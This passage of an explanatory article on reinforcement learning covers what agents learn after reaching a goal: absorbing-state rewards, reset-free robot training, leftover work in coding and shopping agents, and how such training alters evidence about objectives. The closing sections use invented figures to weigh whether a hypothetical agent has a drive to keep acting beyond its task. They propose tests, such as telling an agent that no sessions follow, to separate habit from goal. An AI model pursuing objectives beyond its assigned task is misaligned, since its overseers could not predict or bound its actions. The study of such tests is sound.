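*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) reduces this bias by learning a reward for the absorbing state as well. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) gives the resulting return at the last step, T, as

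R = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γᵗ⁻ᵀ r(s_a, ·), summed from t = T + 1 to infinity

where s_a is the absorbing state. As Kobayashi pointed out, an agent whose rewards are all positive may put off an ending valued at zero. With a reward of 0.5 per step and γ at 0.9, carrying on forever is worth 5 and ending the episode only 0.5. If the algorithm learns a reward of 0.5 for the absorbing state too, ending is worth 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, and the bias disappears.

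The dot in the formula stands for any action, since all actions in the absorbing state have the same reward. The correction therefore affects whether the agent prefers to end the episode, but doesn't teach it what to do afterwards. According to the library's documentation, the correction also doesn't stop the leak, because every algorithm can still exploit the information in the termination condition. By default, the library doesn't let users train GAIL and two other methods on variable-length episodes.

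Hiding the end of an episode from an agent also gives it no practice at continuing past that end. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained agents on Atari games without telling them when an episode had ended, but the software still reset the game. The agent therefore experienced one long run that jumped back to the start from time to time.

### Zero reward or a small cost

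Even if the run continues, the reward after the goal determines what the agent learns. Suppose every episode in the four-cell corridor lasts ten steps, and the agent has a third action, "wait". A light comes on when the agent first reaches the goal in cell 3 and stays on for the rest of the episode. The first arrival gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

An agent that reaches the goal on its third step has seven steps left. With the light on, every action is worth 0 in every cell, so waiting is no better than pacing. Under Q-learning, the estimates for all three actions would end up near zero, and small errors would determine which one the agent chose. Under a policy-gradient method, no action would have an advantage on average, so the agent could keep any habit it had learned on the way to the goal.

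Now suppose each move has a penalty of 0.01 and waiting has none. With the light on, waiting is worth 0 and moving is worth −0.01, so the agent learns to rest. The trip from cell 0 still has a positive value of 0.81 − 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.78. If the penalty per move were more than about 0.30, the trip's value would be negative, and the agent would rest in cell 0 instead.

Without the light, an agent with no memory couldn't tell whether it was in cell 2 before or after reaching the goal. It would have learned that moving right from cell 2 often earns a reward, so it might step back from the goal and return for a reward that was no longer available.

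If the result needs maintaining, the agent needs a reward for maintaining it, not just a penalty for moving. A robot that has to hold a peg upright might learn to let go if training only penalizes effort.

### Learning to undo the task

Fixed-length episodes still need a reset at the end. On a real robot, a person may have to do it, and learning stops until they do. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, and then a reset policy, which has a separate reward for this, tries to return everything to a normal starting state.

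The researchers compared this pair of policies with a single policy that ran without any resets. The task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Once the single policy had caught the ball, it could collect the maximum reward by keeping the ball there, so it got little practice at catching. When they later started it with the ball hanging below the cup, it failed. The pair learned the task because the reset policy kept taking the ball out again.

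Training continued after the catch, and the single policy learned to keep hold of the ball. But the steps spent holding the ball replaced practice the policy needed at catching it. Developers of robot simulators make the opposite trade when they reset a run at the first success, giving up training on what comes after the goal for more practice at reaching it.

The reset policy can also veto actions. If its reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, its value for an action estimates the probability that it could still restore the starting state afterwards. When that estimate falls below a threshold, the software blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy. In a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78%. Another grid had two equally rewarding goals, one of which the agent could never leave. The forward policy did not favor either one,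 but the veto kept the agent out of the inescapable goal. In simulated robot tasks, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training when the robot was pushing a puck, and at most about a tenth as many when a robot was running near a cliff.

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tests such methods with much rarer resets. Ordinary training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to minutes. The researchers suggest that a person could reasonably intervene every few hours to days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. Both ordinary algorithms and those designed to work without resets struggled as interventions became rarer, and often got stuck in one part of the environment.

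The benchmark separates two purposes of training without resets. The first is to prepare a robot for a final test. A robot learning to close a door may have to open it again for practice, but only closing it counts in the test. The second is to have the robot perform well throughout its working life. A robot that keeps a floor clean has no final test, and its score depends on the state of the floor for as long as it works. Only the second purpose requires the robot to maintain its result indefinitely.

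### Removing the ending but keeping the reset

Newer methods have made some progress. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* reports that agents with a learned predictive model of their environment outperformed earlier reset-free methods with less supervision. *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* extends the pairing of forward and reset policies to more varied starting points and goals. But the general problem is still hard. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews tests such as Lifelong Hopper, in which the target speed changes while the robot's physical state carries over. It concludes that one set of reset-free experiments mainly showed how hard learning still is.

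*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* helps locate the difficulty by separating the end of an episode from the reset of the robot. With simple changes to the rewards, a version of the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm without terminations performed as well as the usual version or better, and was less sensitive to the choice of discount factor. But on a modified task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, learning failed when the arm's position was never reset.

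A developer who only wants training to include steps after the goal can therefore keep the resets, as long as success doesn't trigger them. One option is to reset at random. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) found that in small tasks with lookup tables, random resets made learning faster without changing the solution the agent reached. If every step had a 1% chance of a reset, a robot that had just arrived on the cross would get about 100 more steps of training, on average, before the next reset.

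### Robots that inherit their own mess

Another approach gives the agent a new task as soon as the time for the last one is up, without first resetting the scene. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA. The benchmark has 16 simulated tasks of the form "put this object on that plate" across four scenes. During training, each instruction lasts 80 steps. Ordinary training resets the scene after every task, while the other versions reset it after every four tasks or every 32.

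| Scene reset during training | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|
| Every 80 steps (each task) | 65% | 65% |
| Every 320 steps (four tasks) | 37% | 25% |
| Every 2,560 steps (32 tasks) | 0% | 2% |

These scores come from single tasks in tidy scenes. Training with rare resets failed for two reasons. The objects gradually scattered until some lay out of reach or fell off the table, and from then on the robot had no reward to learn from. The arm also began each task wherever the last one had left it, whereas the demonstrations used to pretrain these models typically began from one fixed position.

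Moving the arm back to its usual position between tasks needs no human help. It raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with scene resets every 320 steps, and by 10 points with resets every 2,560. The researchers kept this arm reset in all their later experiments. Resetting the scene often at first and rarely later raised success from 14% to 40%. Also resetting it whenever an object was out of reach raised success the most, to 64%, almost as high as ordinary training. This strategy was still the best with every method limited to 1,000 resets, but it relied on exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras.

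Wu and colleagues adapted a method from Eysenbach and colleagues that trains the robot to put objects back, but it did no better than resetting every 2,560 steps. Putting objects back was as hard to learn as the original task, and the robot could push things out of reach while practicing. Wu and colleagues don't describe a veto on irreversible actions in their version, which may partly explain why it did worse than the original method.

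Less frequent resets did help models with later tasks. The researchers compared models trained with resets every 80 steps, or after every task, and every 320 steps on sequences of four tasks in crowded scenes. The models did about equally well on the first task. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time when trained with less frequent resets and 26% when trained with more frequent ones. SpatialVLA succeeded 33% and 18% of the time. By the fourth task, less frequent resets had nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's. The advantage also appeared with sequences the models had not practiced.

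One possible explanation, which Wu and colleagues favor, is that the models became used to untidy scenes. The same models also did better on single tasks with overlapping or cluttered objects, which supports this explanation. For SpatialVLA, success with overlapping objects rose from 55.2% to 64.3%.

The models may also have learned to leave a better scene behind. As written, the training objective adds up rewards across tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 80 steps later counts for about 45% of its value, so an action at the end of one task can get credit for making the next one easier. A smartphone agent whose leftover files affect only the next episode gets no such credit. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could leave the scene as it is between tasks but stop counting later rewards at each new instruction. If the advantage disappeared, the models had probably been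 learning to prepare for the next task.

### Language-model agents and leftover work

Language-model agents also have trouble with what earlier work leaves behind. *SWE-Residual* (2026) retested three coding agents on tasks they had solved from a clean start, this time with earlier work still in place. The agents failed 62–81% of the time, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. Some of these failures could be due to chance, because an agent that solves a task once might fail on a second clean attempt.

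Work left over from one task can also help with the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one condition the agents kept their conversation and files from one problem to the next, and in the other they started afresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents scored 24 points higher with their history than without it, on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the difference had shrunk to 1.2 points. The researchers chose problems with shared structure and did not train the agents between them, so the agents had to use their history without having practiced on such a series.

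*No Reset*, a 2026 paper by Romain Froger and colleagues, addresses that lack of practice. According to Voss's (2026) news article about the paper, *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, they turned the separate tasks in two benchmarks into sequences. The benchmarks are SWE-Bench Pro and *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), whose simulated environments run asynchronously instead of waiting for the agent. In the sequences, conversation history, memory, files and the effects of earlier actions carry over from one task to the next. Agents that did well on separate tasks were noticeably less reliable on the sequences. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences made them more reliable, including on kinds of tasks they had not trained on. Voss gives no figures for these effects, so it is unclear how much of the lost reliability the training restored.

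A shopping task in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) shows how a sequence can reward work done after a goal. The agent makes six related purchases in six sessions. Its files survive between sessions, but the software clears the conversation, so the agent has to write down any customer requirements it will need later. A note written after the first purchase can't help with that purchase, but it can earn credit by helping with the second. A note written after the sixth has no use, so an agent that can count the sessions has a reason to stop taking notes at the end, just as the hopping robot with a clock had a reason to throw itself forward.

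But each session before the last leads to another purchase, and each change of instruction in CRONOS brings another object to move. An agent trained on such sequences learns to leave things ready for the next task, but not what to do when no task follows.

Some training sequences could include wake-ups with no work. Suppose 5% of wake-ups bring a job with a reward of 1, and looking for work reduces reward by 0.01, as does every action after that. Looking then has an expected gain of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The best policy is to look once and, if there is no job, go back to sleep, because any further action would only reduce reward. If no wake-up in training ever brought a job, the agent would learn not to look and would miss work after deployment.

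### How this training changes the evidence

Once training rewards or penalizes steps after the goal, behavior there partly reflects the reward design. If a robot has learned to rest on the cross because it was penalized 0.01 for moving, its resting doesn't show that it is a satisficer. If developers rewarded a robot for restoring the starting position, it may take the ball out of the cup without being dissatisfied with its catch. An observer who doesn't know how the robot was rewarded could easily misread either behavior.

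This training can also give an agent a new objective. If a robot learns to leave objects within reach because later tasks depend on it, it may go around an obstacle to do so. The tests for telling habits from objectives still apply, but evidence of an objective would show that the robot had learned what its developers rewarded. An experimenter could tell the shopping agent that no more sessions will follow. If it kept taking notes, that would suggest a habit, while stopping would suggest that it had been writing them for later use.

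Longer episodes can also distinguish reward functions that were indistinguishable when every episode ended at the goal. Suppose the robot reaches the cross on the third step of a ten-step episode. If it earns 1 for every step on the cross, staying gives a return of 8 and leaving at once gives 1, ignoring the discount. If it earns 1 only for its first arrival, staying and leaving both give 1. The two reward functions now lead to different updates, so the trained robots can differ.

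For steps that training has covered, an observer can no longer explain continued effort by the agent's lack of practice at stopping. Suppose, using invented figures, that without such practice an agent with a drive to keep acting continues after the goal 90% of the time, and an agent without one continues 60% of the time out of habit. Continuing then favors a drive by only 1.5 to 1. If training has penalized unnecessary actions, the figures might fall to 50% and 5%, and continuing would favor a drive by 10 to 1. Resting would become weaker evidence against a drive, favoring its absence by 1.9 to 1 (95% against 50%), down from 4 to 1 (40% against 10%).

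The 5% figure is valid only if the training worked. A robot that has not yet learned that resting increases its reward will also keep moving, so the experimenter should first check that its reward after the goal had stopped improving.

Developers can also easily overestimate what the training has covered. Fifty steps of practice on the cross may be enough for the 5,000th step if the robot's observations stay the same, as they did for the simulated robot that hopped for a million steps, but the practice may not help if something new appears. Suppose one robot earned 1 for every different cross it reached and another earned 1 for the first cross only. If the training floor had just one cross and moving carried a small penalty, both would learn to rest there. Their rewards during training would have been identical, so nobody could predict from the reward functions whether either robot would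 set off when a second cross appeared. Developers could put a second cross in some of the training episodes, but they would then have to decide whether to reward reaching it, and the robot's behavior toward it would reflect their decision.
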